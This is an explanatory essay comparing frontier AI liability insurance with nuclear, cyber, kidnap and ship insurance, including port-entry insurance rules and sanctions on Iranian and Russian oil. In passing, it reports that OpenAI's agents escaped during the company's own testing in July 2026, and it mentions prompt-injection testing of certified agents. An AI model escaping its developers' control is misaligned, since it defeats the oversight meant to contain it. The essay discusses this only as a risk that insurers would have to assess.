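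Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer spends $5 million helping a developer secure its models, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer developer a lower premium the following year. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers as a group may gain from keeping long-term risks high, because risk creates demand for insurance. They do not claim that insurers do this on purpose. A single insurer has less reason to keep risks high, because it can take customers from its rivals by reducing claims and prices.

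Liability insurers can also cut claims by helping customers avoid blame. Trout considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. Research on American insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims found that the insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. An AI developer's insurer might likewise pay for lawyers who keep test failures out of written records, which would lower the insurer's costs and leave victims with less evidence. Strict liability reduces this incentive because victims don't have to prove carelessness.

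### Trout's test

Trout proposes a two-step test for when insurance reduces harm overall. The first step is to consider how careful firms would be without insurance. If they would already take the right amount of care, insurers can at best restore it. If they would take too little, insurers could make them more careful. The developer with only $10 billion in assets would have taken too little, since it declined the precaution until a well-priced policy made it worthwhile.

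Bankruptcy is only one reason firms take too little care. Trout argues that frontier developers are racing for market share, and that each underinvests in safety research because rivals can copy the results. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, yet each would rather the others paid to prevent it. Some may expect the government to rescue them, and start-up founders tend to be overconfident.

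Trout finds that insurers try harder to make their customers safer when they have a few large customers than when they have thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Rare and very large losses also force insurers to study how accidents happen, because an insurer that waited for claims data could go bankrupt before it had any. Mutual insurers have the best record, because their policyholders own the insurer and so have reason to watch one another.

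The liability rule also affects whether insurers push firms to be safer. In negligence cases, courts largely judge a firm by the normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered every developer might prefer that nobody raise the standard, because a better practice at one company would make the others look careless. Under strict liability, it would not have this reason.

Trout applies the test to frontier AI and finds that insurance could bring a large benefit, but that insurers will not deliver it unless governments intervene. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, developed an AI safety standard called AIUC-1, though it did not fund the research. The test organises the question well, but it is qualitative. Trout does not estimate the size of either effect, so where moral hazard is strong and the insurer is also diligent, deciding which matters more still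 requires evidence.

### Cars, workplaces and fuel tanks

Car insurance provides evidence for both sides. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths, a clear case of moral hazard. But Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied American drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them another 30% safer. The study separates that initial difference from the effect of monitoring, so it is good evidence that monitoring makes volunteers safer. It does not show how monitoring would affect drivers, or AI developers, who would refuse it.

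Long-run trends are much harder to interpret. American deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives part of the credit to insurers' crash ratings and lobbying, but roads, medicine and traffic law also improved. Trout also notes that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after new laws had made employers liable and insurers had sent in safety engineers, but machinery was changing during those years too.

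Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence from workplaces. Insurers improved safety, especially at large firms, when they adjusted each employer's premium to its own claims. This makes sense because a large employer has enough accidents each year for its record to indicate its level of risk. The method would not work for AI catastrophes. Developers with a 1% and a 0.1% annual chance of disaster would probably both have clean records for decades, so an insurer would have to base premiums on inspections instead.

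Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after an American state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for leak-prone tanks. Leaks fell by more than a fifth. The study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance that ignored risk, so it does not show that insured owners had fewer leaks than they would have had without insurance. Insurers could also judge a tank largely from its age and construction, whereas no similarly simple features are known to predict whether an AI model is dangerous.

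The results are worse for routine pollution. Trout cites one study in which insured firms polluted more and another in which insurance helped only slightly. Trout thinks insurers reduce catastrophic pollution more reliably than routine pollution, which would be encouraging for AI if the pattern holds elsewhere.

Insurers' records can also help others improve safety. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists studied malpractice insurers' files to learn how patients had been injured and worked out what to change. Trout and colleagues report that the resulting practices helped cause a sharp fall in deaths.

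### Nuclear power

The strongest example for supporters is American nuclear power, where a few firms run plants that could cause enormous losses. In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability, made insurance compulsory and promised government money for losses above the private cover. Insurers then pooled their capacity in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of the compulsory liability policy.

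Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear operator's insurance pays for an accident. Victims can still sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, for example, but the operator's insurance pays on the supplier's behalf. In many other countries, victims can sue only the operator. After a serious accident, American operators must also give up most of their legal defences, which brings the rule close to strict liability.

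If a nuclear accident costs more than the $500 million of private insurance at the site, contributions from all reactor operators bring the total available to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. The operator that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor than the others, so fear of damages gives operators little reason to take care, and the system relies on plant inspectors.

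American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect each site, send the operator recommendations, and calculate an Engineering Rating Factor that can add a surcharge to the premium. According to research that Trout cites, the ratings correlate with federal inspectors' reports and with a private index kept by the industry's safety body. This correlation is good evidence that the insurer can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that the surcharge made any plant safer.

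The premiums also implied a fairly good estimate of the danger. A 1981 study inferred from them that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, or once a year if 400 reactors were running. The leading government report, from 1975, had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. A later study of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. However, insurers add a margin for uncertainty, so caution may explain some of their apparent accuracy. The 1981 study also appeared after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which could have affected the premiums it used.

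Nuclear plant operators own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers damage to their plants and the cost of outages. Its members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and share good practice. Trout describes a company that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute raised the warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

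In 1975 Congress made nuclear operators share one another's losses, with payments due only after an accident. The operators did not set up an effective way of policing one another until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying the mutual's premiums in advance. This is a reason to doubt that shared residual liability, under which AI developers would pay for a bankrupt rival's disaster, would by itself lead them to inspect one another before one happens.

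Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold, and Trout credits insurers with a good part of the decline. But a federal regulator that could shut any plant was also inspecting the reactors. Every operator faced the regulator, the insurer and the institute at once, so there are no uninsured plants for comparison.

### Whether the nuclear cap is a subsidy

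Critics call the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing for damage above it. In principle, the subsidy equals the chance of an accident that exceeds the cap multiplied by the damage above the cap. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage above the cap. If the annual chance per reactor is one in a million, the subsidy is worth $100,000 per reactor each year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $10 million. People who disagree about reactor safety will therefore disagree about the size of the subsidy.

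Defenders of the nuclear liability cap reply, as Trout does for AI, that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. It does, but an operator facing bankruptcy risks losing the whole company, whereas the cap lets it survive. The cap also makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is when companies decide what to build. The same objection would apply to a cap for AI, because developers that did not pay for the largest disasters would have too little reason to hold back on training and selling dangerous models, even if an insurer made each model somewhat safer.

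### Cyber insurance

Schwarcz (Abraham's coauthor) and Wolff base their doubts about AI on cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures. For years, American companies had to report little except breaches of personal data, and most kept other attacks quiet to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. Insurers therefore could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Early policies mostly covered data breaches because insurers had some data on them.

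Insurers gathered more data as they sold more policies, but attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, when staff moved to poorly secured home networks. The pandemic is a plausible cause for those years, but it cannot explain the rise in 2019.

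Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. An insurer might ask on a questionnaire whether a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and the company could truthfully answer yes while leaving its most important server unprotected. Better checks cost money and annoy customers, and brokers push insurers to keep the checks light. Insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often saw little benefit.

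Insurers did not always learn from claims. After an attack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, and some of these lawyers do not want a record of which safeguards failed, because a plaintiff might obtain it. This reduces the policyholder's risk of losing in court, but the policyholder also learns less about how to stop the next attack.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have nonetheless priced the total risk well. In 2017, despite two very costly global attacks, they paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. This ratio shows that the business was profitable, partly because of exclusions and low limits, as Trout concedes. But it is almost no evidence of whether customers became more secure. An insurer that doubled its premiums while claims stayed the same would halve the ratio without preventing any attacks.

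Insurers' practice has improved since the ransomware losses. In the 2026 article, Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. They have also agreed on some requirements, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each device for signs of an attack. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims, and found fewer incidents at companies with certain controls. This suggests the questionnaires provide some useful information. But companies that adopt one control tend to be careful in other ways, so this comparison probably overstates the controls' effect.

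CSIS argues that underwriters' demands largely determined how American companies protected their computers, but that the market never built a reliable way to check compliance. If both claims are right, insurers changed what companies bought and reported more than how secure they were.

### Kidnap insurance

Kidnap insurance can encourage kidnapping, because a kidnapper who expects an insurer to pay will probably demand more, and high ransoms attract more kidnappers. In a 2017 article on Lloyd's of London as a "private regime", the economist Anja Shortland explains how the few insurers that dominate this market keep ransoms down.

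Kidnap insurers normally repay a ransom only after the victim's family or employer has raised and paid it, so kidnappers bargain with people who have limited cash. Customers must keep the policy secret. Insurers also pay for specialist negotiators, who start low and raise their offers slowly to persuade the kidnappers that little money is left. An insurer that paid quickly to free its own customer would raise ransoms for other insurers' customers. Because there are few insurers, the others would notice and could put pressure on it.

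Shortland explains well how the kidnap insurance market works, but cannot show how many kidnappings would happen without it. Trout mentions anecdotal evidence that banning kidnap insurance has reduced kidnapping in some places. That could be true even if Shortland is right, because disciplined insurers may keep ransoms well below what careless insurers would pay but still above what uninsured families would pay.

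Kidnap insurance qualifies the lessons of cyber insurance for AI. Kidnappers, like hackers, adapt to their victims' defences, but the few insurers that cover kidnapping can cooperate against them. Cyber insurance has many more sellers, so an insurer that refused to pay ransoms or demanded strict controls could lose customers to a less strict competitor.

### Which of these frontier AI resembles

There are perhaps ten frontier developers, and potential losses run into the billions, so an insurer could afford to keep several engineers working on each developer. If a single insurer or mutual covered them all, no rival could profit from its safety research without paying for it. In these respects AI resembles nuclear power and does fairly well on Trout's test.

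But an insurer would know far less about AI than about a reactor. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with dozens of others that use similar designs and have run for decades. Schwarcz and Wolff note that companies need not report many AI incidents, and that a hacked company may never learn the attacker used AI. Most insurers do not employ people who can examine a frontier model. Even experts agree on few safety measures beyond broad ones such as audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

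The speed of AI progress makes this worse. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling about every four months, it will grow eightfold during a one-year policy. A reactor changes very little in a year, so the results of a January inspection are still useful in December. An AI insurer would have to test each new model and be able to change the policy's conditions mid-term.

Trout argues that AI is easier to assess than nuclear power was at the start, because insurers can attack a running model cheaply and as often as they like, whereas nobody can melt down a reactor to test it. This helps with faults that testers can trigger, such as an agent revealing patients' records when prompted in a certain way, but much less with failures that appear only when thousands of agents interact or that nobody thought to test for.

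Insurers' record with other disasters supports that distinction. Trout finds that they do reasonably well with dangers they have identified, even when data is poor. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion because they had covered terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. An AI insurer might therefore handle an attack on hospitals, which people have discussed for years, much better than a disaster nobody has foreseen.

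Trout suggests that insurers who cannot judge how careful a developer is could still charge by the scale of its operations. A developer that doubled its use of AI agents would pay more, which would slow the race somewhat. But two developers of the same size would pay the same premium even if only one secured its models. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that customers treated this way conclude that safety spending is not worth it, and the moral hazard in the opening example would remain.

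Insurers of frontier AI therefore seem to face customers like those of nuclear insurers and information problems like those of cyber insurers. The information problems are easier to change by law. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that developers should have to disclose more about incidents and safeguards, as California now requires. Cyber insurance suffered because such rules came late. Congress did not pass a general reporting requirement for attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, more than two decades after insurers sold the first cyber policies.

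### What AI insurers now require

Most insurers do not yet set safety conditions for AI. CSIS calls their approach "regulation by withdrawal," because they exclude AI instead of telling customers what they must do to get cover. A few assess the risk before offering cover. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI, similar to the old cyber questionnaires. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgage applications before insuring its performance, which is closer to a nuclear inspection.

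The most developed set of requirements is AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from Trout's employer. It has six principles and covers problems such as hallucinations and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. According to the assurance company LRQA, a commercial partner in the scheme, auditors examine a company's policies, controls and technical safeguards, and its agents face thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. Early adopters include the software companies UiPath and Intercom and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, which insured its voice agents after certification. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry.

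Testing agents every quarter is clearly better than asking their owners questions once a year. If the Nairobi hospital bought a certified agent, it would know that someone had recently tried to break the agent. But an insurer can learn little from a finished product's certificate about how the developer of the underlying model trained and secured it. Certification might not have caught a failure like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own testing.

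The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also has mixed incentives. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million to provide insurance, audits and certification together, and that its investors included Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder. Paying claims on the agents it certifies gives it good reason to test them hard, but selling certificates gives it reason not to fail too many customers. The balance depends partly on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. The best evidence on the standard would come from comparing claims from similar certified and uncertified agents, but the company launched publicly only in July 2025 and has had little time to collect it.

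Trout and colleagues, who include people from the same company, several insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose stronger practices for the whole market. Insurers would use test results to set premiums and work with model providers to monitor customers' safeguards during the policy. Before settling a major claim, they could require a technical report on what went wrong, which would address the secrecy that has held back cyber insurance. There is some evidence that underwriters are currently too trusting. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys asked different groups different questions.

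The same proposals would have insurers exclude, for now, losses that arise when an upstream model provider fails. An insurer that followed this advice would have a financial reason to check how a hospital set up its agent, but not to inspect the frontier developer whose model could disable hundreds of hospitals at once. Only an insurer with a large policy on the developer would have a financial reason to inspect it, and a developer with Anthropic's $131 billion could cancel the policy if it found the inspections unwelcome.

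## Ship insurance as a condition of entering port

Many ports turn away ships that have no liability insurance, and a port can apply this rule to any ship, whatever flag it flies. A shipowner therefore cannot drop its insurance as easily as an AI developer could. Insurers can then add their own conditions, which the owner has to meet to keep trading.

### How a port checks a ship's cover

Suppose a Greek company owns a tanker registered in Liberia and wants to deliver oil to Rotterdam. The state of registration is mainly responsible for enforcing rules on how a ship is built and crewed, and an owner can pick a state that enforces them loosely. But once the tanker enters a Dutch port, it comes under Dutch authority, and the Netherlands can set conditions for letting it in.

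The Civil Liability Convention, the tanker treaty that followed TOVALOP, requires any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to be insured up to the treaty's liability limit. The insurer confirms the cover in a document called a blue card. For a Liberian tanker, Liberia's registry uses the card to issue a certificate, which the tanker carries for port inspectors to see. Member states must apply the rule to tankers entering their ports, even those from states outside the convention. Victims of a spill can claim directly from the insurer, so they don't have to pursue the owner as Britain did after the *Torrey Canyon*.

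Later treaties require similar certificates for spills of ships' own fuel and for the removal of wrecks. EU law also requires ships of 300 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) or more to carry insurance for other maritime claims. If one member state expels a ship for lacking this insurance, the others must refuse it entry until the owner provides proof of insurance.

### The clubs and their shared cover

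Most owners get their blue cards from protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities for injuries, pollution and damaged cargo. Separate hull insurance covers damage to the ship itself. Twelve clubs make up the International Group, which covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to The Royal Gazette. The group issued blue cards for 85% of the world fleet by tonnage at one annual renewal, according to Lloyd's List's *$750m pool deficit is spectre at renewal round feast*.

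The clubs share large claims and buy reinsurance together. UK P&I Club (2025) set out the layers of this arrangement for the policy year that began in February 2026. The last column shows who would pay a $1 billion claim, which is the most the clubs cover for a single oil spill.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Share of a $1 billion claim |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The owner's own club | $10 million |
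| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs, through a pool | $90 million |
| $100 million to $750 million | Mostly reinsurers | $650 million |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | Reinsurers | $250 million |
| $1.5 billion to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers | None |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate policy | None |

The clubs also own a captive insurer in Bermuda called Hydra. It reinsures the pool above $30 million, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs, and pays roughly the first $100 million of each year's claims in the layer above the pool. This keeps within the group some premium that would otherwise go to commercial reinsurers.

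The rate owners pay for the joint reinsurance depends on the type of ship. The owner of a crude oil tanker of 160,000 gross tons pays about $92,000 for the year. This year the rate rose 15% for container ships and fell 8% for crude tankers, in line with recent claims. Careless and careful tanker owners pay the same rate per ton for this part of the premium, but each club can adjust the rest to the owner's record.

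Sharing claims gives the clubs a reason to care about one another's standards, since a club that admits badly run ships can cost the other eleven money. The clubs also restrict price competition. When an owner moves to another club, the new club generally may not undercut the old one's rate in the first year. This partly answers Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that after an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can take that customer. Competition authorities dislike such agreements, and the European Commission has examined the clubs' arrangements several times, most recently closing an investigation in 2012 without taking action.

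A malicious cyberattack could hit many ships at once, so reinsurers cap their total payments above $750 million for such claims at $1.6 billion a year, a kind of limit that would also matter for AI. The clubs share any shortfall among themselves.

### Classification societies

A blue card shows that someone will pay for an accident, but it is little evidence that the ship is sound. To judge soundness, the clubs rely on classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV that write technical rules for hulls and machinery. A society approves a ship's plans and inspects the ship during construction. Its surveyors then inspect the ship about once a year and carry out a much fuller survey every five years, which includes measuring how far the steel has worn away.

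Clubs require their members' ships to stay "in class", meaning certified by a classification society the club accepts. If the owner ignores a repair the society's surveyor has demanded, the society can suspend the ship's class, and the club can then refuse to pay claims. Clubs also send their own surveyors to some ships, particularly old ones. The Greek owner therefore has to satisfy a surveyor to keep its club's cover, and it needs that cover, or cover from another acceptable insurer, to unload in Rotterdam.

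Certification is weakened because the shipowner chooses the classification society and pays its fees. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil, although the Italian society RINA had certified it. French courts convicted RINA along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. In the same year an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against another society over the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank in 2002. A society that certifies an unsafe ship may therefore have to pay for the damage, but this depends heavily on where the victims sue.

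### The United States and the clubs, 1990–1998

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 37,000 tonnes of crude oil in Alaska in March 1989. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made owners and operators strictly liable for spills up to a limit. The limit for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton, or $192 million for a ship of 160,000 tons. An owner who was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule could lose this limit.

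Shipowners also had to prove they could pay up to the limit. The Coast Guard would issue a certificate of financial responsibility to those who did, and could keep other ships out of American waters. The deadline for most tankers was 28 December 1994.

The clubs refused to provide the proof. Under the American rule, a guarantor had to let victims claim from it directly and give up most of the defences in its policy, such as the owner's failure to pay premiums. *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1994) reports that the clubs' chairman told Congress the clubs could not take on "a multitude of unknown potential claimants" on these terms, possibly without a financial limit. The Coast Guard's commandant replied that Congress had expressly capped what a guarantor could owe, and that the clubs had given similar guarantees under earlier American law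 since 1970.

Many in the industry predicted a "train wreck" in which tankers stopped serving the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, doubted this would happen because American trade made up about a third of all oil moved by sea. The clubs held out, and in December 1994 the board of one of them still declined to accept direct claims, according to West P&I's *OPA 90* (1994).

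Two new companies in Bermuda, Shoreline and First Line, offered the guarantees instead. They required owners to keep their ordinary club cover, so they expected to pay only when a club did not. According to Maritime Reporter (1994), First Line would pay if, for example, the ship was out of class or the owner had not paid the club. The deadline passed without disruption. According to testimony in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997), more than half the tanker fleet came to rely on these two companies. The Coast Guard had estimated that the programme would cost $450 million a year at worst, and the actual cost was about $70 million.

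Small firms bore more of that cost than large ones. An owner with enough assets in the United States could insure itself, and many more did so after the deadline. A Texan company that chartered tankers to unload supertankers offshore paid over $1 million for certificates in 1995, on a business of about $50 million, while its main competitor insured itself. In *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1996), the U.S. Coast Guard concedes that self-insurance is less reliable than a guarantee, because a company's assets can disappear without the Coast Guard knowing.

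The new guarantees covered cases where the clubs might not pay, though tanker owners called them phantom insurance because the clubs were already paying for spills. The Royal Gazette's *First Line facing new COFR threat* reports that the Coast Guard ordered First Line to pay $300,000 to remove a ship stranded off Honolulu, and that the ship's owners were believed to be bankrupt and could not be found.

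The clubs never became guarantors, but the managers of three of them helped set up another guarantor, SIGCo, according to Gard's *US pollution* (1996). By January 1998 SIGCo led the market (UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998)). The clubs still supply only letters confirming that a ship is insured with them, according to West P&I's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90)*. The liability limit for most large tankers has risen to $2,500 per gross ton.

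The episode suggests that an insurer's refusal before a deadline is weak evidence that nobody will sell the cover. But conditions favoured the United States because few shipowners could afford to give up its market, the law capped the guarantor's liability, and the clubs' existing cover made the extra guarantee cheap.

### Iranian oil in 2012

The European Union used the same dependence on insurance to restrict Iran's oil trade. From 1 July 2012, as part of its sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, it banned European insurers from covering shipments of Iranian oil. The ban affected ships that never came near Europe, because the International Group reinsured about 95% of the world's oil tankers, according to InsureReinsure. West P&I's *Iran Sanctions* (2012) told members outside the EU that they could still lawfully carry the oil between non-European ports but would have to find cover elsewhere.

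Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012. Much of the fall came before the insurance measures, although the U.S. Energy Information Administration calls them "particularly effective". Rhodium Group's *The impact of Iran sanctions six months in* (2012) found that customers were already buying only 1.6 million barrels a day in April, as European refiners prepared for an embargo and China argued with Iran over price.

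The change from June to July is better evidence of the insurance ban's effect. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that Iran's oil exports to its main Asian buyers, which the European embargo did not bind, halved in July from 1.28 million barrels a day in June. Even that drop may overstate the effect, because American sanctions on banks that handled payments for Iranian oil began three days before the ban.

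Buyers soon found ways around the ban. Japan's government offered to cover up to $7.6 billion of claims for each ship, according to Insurance Journal. South Korean and Chinese buyers asked Iran to deliver the oil on its own tankers, which made Iran responsible for the insurance. India allowed some refiners to do the same, but Iran had too few ships of the size one refiner needed. Indian shipowners also thought the cover from local insurers was inadequate. By late August, traders expected exports to recover in September.

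These substitutes kept the oil moving, but if an Iranian tanker had caused a large spill off South Korea, the victims would have depended on Iran to pay.

### The Russian oil price cap

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments wanted to cut its oil revenue without taking its oil off the market. That December, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia set a cap of $60 a barrel on Russian crude. Their insurers and shipping companies could insure or ship the oil only if the buyer had paid no more than that. Unlike the ban on Iranian shipments, the cap relied on insurers to keep covering shipments and to check the price.

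Insurers were badly placed to check the price of the cargo. A club knows a ship's age, owner and claims record, but it takes no part in the sale. It relied on a signed statement from its customer, who often relied on a statement from a trader. A seller could keep the stated price under the cap by inflating the charge for freight. Western governments tightened the rules in late 2023 by requiring new statements for each voyage, but the clubs still could not see the price directly.

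Russia and its customers also built up a so-called shadow fleet, made up largely of old tankers with obscure owners and no cover from the International Group. Estimates of its size range from several hundred ships to well over a thousand, depending on the definition. Some of these ships have policies from Russian insurers backed by a state reinsurer, and India has approved several of those insurers for ships calling at its ports. Sanctions might prevent such an insurer from paying European victims of a spill, even if it were willing.

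Other ships have carried worthless insurance certificates. In late 2024 Norwegian authorities acted against Ro Marine, an unlicensed company whose name appeared on the certificates of dozens of ships, many of them in the Russian trade. A port official who checked only that a ship had a certificate would have let these ships in.

The governments have since set different caps. In June 2026 the United States still had its cap at $60, while the EU, Britain and Canada had lowered theirs to $44.10 (Lin, 2026, *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain*). The American Club, a New York-based member of the International Group, follows the lower European figure because it buys reinsurance in Britain and Europe. So the EU and Britain can set terms for an American insurer as long as it needs reinsurers there.

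### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Lin reports that traffic fell from an average of 135 ships a day in February to fewer than 10 in early March. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance clubs halt ship war risk cover in Persian Gulf* (2026) lists seven insurance clubs that announced in the first days of the war that they were cancelling war-risk cover in the Persian Gulf. Many people concluded that insurers had closed the strait.

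The cancellations were much narrower than that. Gard's *Notice of cancellation for war risks* (2026), dated 1 March, explains that Gard's reinsurers had cancelled first. Gard then gave its customers the minimum 72 hours' notice, and the change took effect on 5 March. It applied to fixed-price policies, mostly for companies that charter ships, while shipowners' mutual war cover continued. A second club's notice, *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business* (Mertens, 2026), made the same distinction.

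Hull insurers did cancel cover, but mainly to raise the price. The premium rose from 0.25% of a ship's value before the war to about 5% by mid-March, according to Lin and Claims Journal (2026). For a $100 million tanker, that is an increase from $250,000 to $5 million. If the tanker carried 2 million barrels of oil, the new premium came to $2.50 a barrel, and many cargoes could still be profitable at that price.

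The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) surveyed the main war insurers in its market and found that 88% of those that replied were still willing to insure hulls there. It attributed the collapse in traffic to danger, citing 23 attacks and at least 11 deaths by 23 March. The association represents insurers and had reason to deflect blame, but other evidence supports its account. The broker Arthur J. Gallagher also said that cover was available (Bloomberg's *War Insurance Available for Ships Crossing Hormuz, LMA Says* (2026)). More than 60% of the ships that did cross in the first three weeks had links to Iran or had negotiated Iran's permission, so the ships that kept crossing were largely those Iran was least likely to attack.

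In response, a US government agency and a group of insurers led by Chubb built up a $40 billion reinsurance facility for the strait, half of it public money (Cueto, *DFC, Chubb expand maritime reinsurance to $40 billion*). Lin reports that uptake was slow, which also suggests that a shortage of insurance was not what kept ships away.

Insurers had a small influence on what ships did. After new attacks in July, some advised owners to pause their voyages (Claims Journal's *Sources* (2026)). Others considered forbidding owners to pay Iran for safe passage, according to The Maritime Executive's *Marine Insurers May Ban Payments to Iran for Hormuz Transits*. Some captains kept going, and Longley's *No Lights, No Radio* (2026) described tankers still making the crossing in October despite the risk of attack.

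### Whether insurance has made ships safer

Tankers spill oil far less often than they used to. Spills of seven tonnes or more averaged almost 80 a year in the 1970s, 6.3 a year in the 2010s and seven a year so far this decade, according to ITOPF (2026), the federation that tanker owners set up to run TOVALOP and that now advises on spills. The six in 2025 released about 4,000 tonnes of oil in total. These figures exclude spills caused by acts of war.

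Insurance alone cannot explain the fall in spills. Lloyd's Register dates from 1760 and the first clubs from the nineteenth century, so both were well established when spills were at their worst. If they contributed to the fall, they did so by becoming stricter, at a time when other controls on tankers were also changing. European states began coordinating their port inspections in 1982, a treaty on pollution from ships took effect in 1983, and oil companies started sharing their tanker inspection reports in 1993.

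Researchers have measured the effects of some of these other causes. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull, which puts a second skin between the oil and the sea, reduces the average spill in a tanker accident by 62%. The Oil Pollution Act and later treaty rules required double hulls and phased out single-hulled tankers. Using Swedish records, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found in 2008 that after a port inspection, ships had 63% fewer faults at their next inspection. This is good evidence that owners respond to inspectors who can detain a ship, though accidents need not fall by as much as faults.

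The American certificates show how hard it is to separate insurers' influence on ship maintenance from that of other measures. In 1996 the Coast Guard official in charge of the certificates told Congress that inspectors had been seeing better maintained ships since the Oil Pollution Act. But the same law had also raised liability, ordered double hulls and required spill response plans. The guarantors Shoreline and First Line had been in business for only 18 months, so they could hardly have contributed much to the improvement.

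Comparing the shadow fleet with insured tankers would not show whether insurance prevents spills either, because the shadow fleet's ships are older and many switch off their tracking signals, which makes collisions likelier whoever insures them. The clubs probably do keep some bad ships out of major ports, since they can refuse cover and they lose money on accidents. But the number of spills this has prevented is much less clear than the effect of double hulls. The evidence that compulsory cover gets victims paid is stronger, because they can collect from the insurer even when the owner cannot be found.

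### What control through ports requires

A state that wants to control ships through their insurance needs a checkpoint that they have to pass. Ports work well because cargo has to come ashore somewhere, but ships can avoid any particular port. Tankers can transfer oil to one another at sea, and ships can pass through the Danish straits without entering a Danish port. In December 2024, twelve European countries agreed to ask suspected shadow tankers in such waters for proof of insurance, but the law of the sea gives foreign ships a right of passage, so a captain could usually decline to answer and sail on. Even the American rule had a gap, because a ship between three and twelve miles from the coast that was not transferring oil was liable for any spill but did not need a certificate.

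Port officials must also be able to tell good cover from bad. This is easy when an inspector can confirm a blue card with one of twelve well-known clubs, and much harder when the document names an unfamiliar company. The United States dealt with this by vetting guarantors in advance and making them pay even if the owner had lied about the ship. One insurer complained to Congress that it could charge $200 to cover a barge described as carrying no oil, then owe $10 million because the barge turned out to be an oil carrier. The rule was hard on insurers, but it gave them a strong reason to check what they were covering. A similar rule could not have made the clubs good at judging Russian oil prices.

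Insurance requirements for entering port work better when there are few insurers. In 2012 the EU could reach about 95% of tankers by regulating one group of clubs and its reinsurers. But a small group can also refuse together, as the clubs did in 1994, and its members may all lose cover at once if they share reinsurers. For example, reinsurers now exclude war risks for ships trading with Russia and Ukraine, and the clubs have managed to buy back only $125 million of cover for the current year. Restricting states through a few insurers also gives those states a reason to create others. Iran insured its own tankers and Russia built up a state-backed alternative, and each new insurer that ports accept weakens the next restriction.

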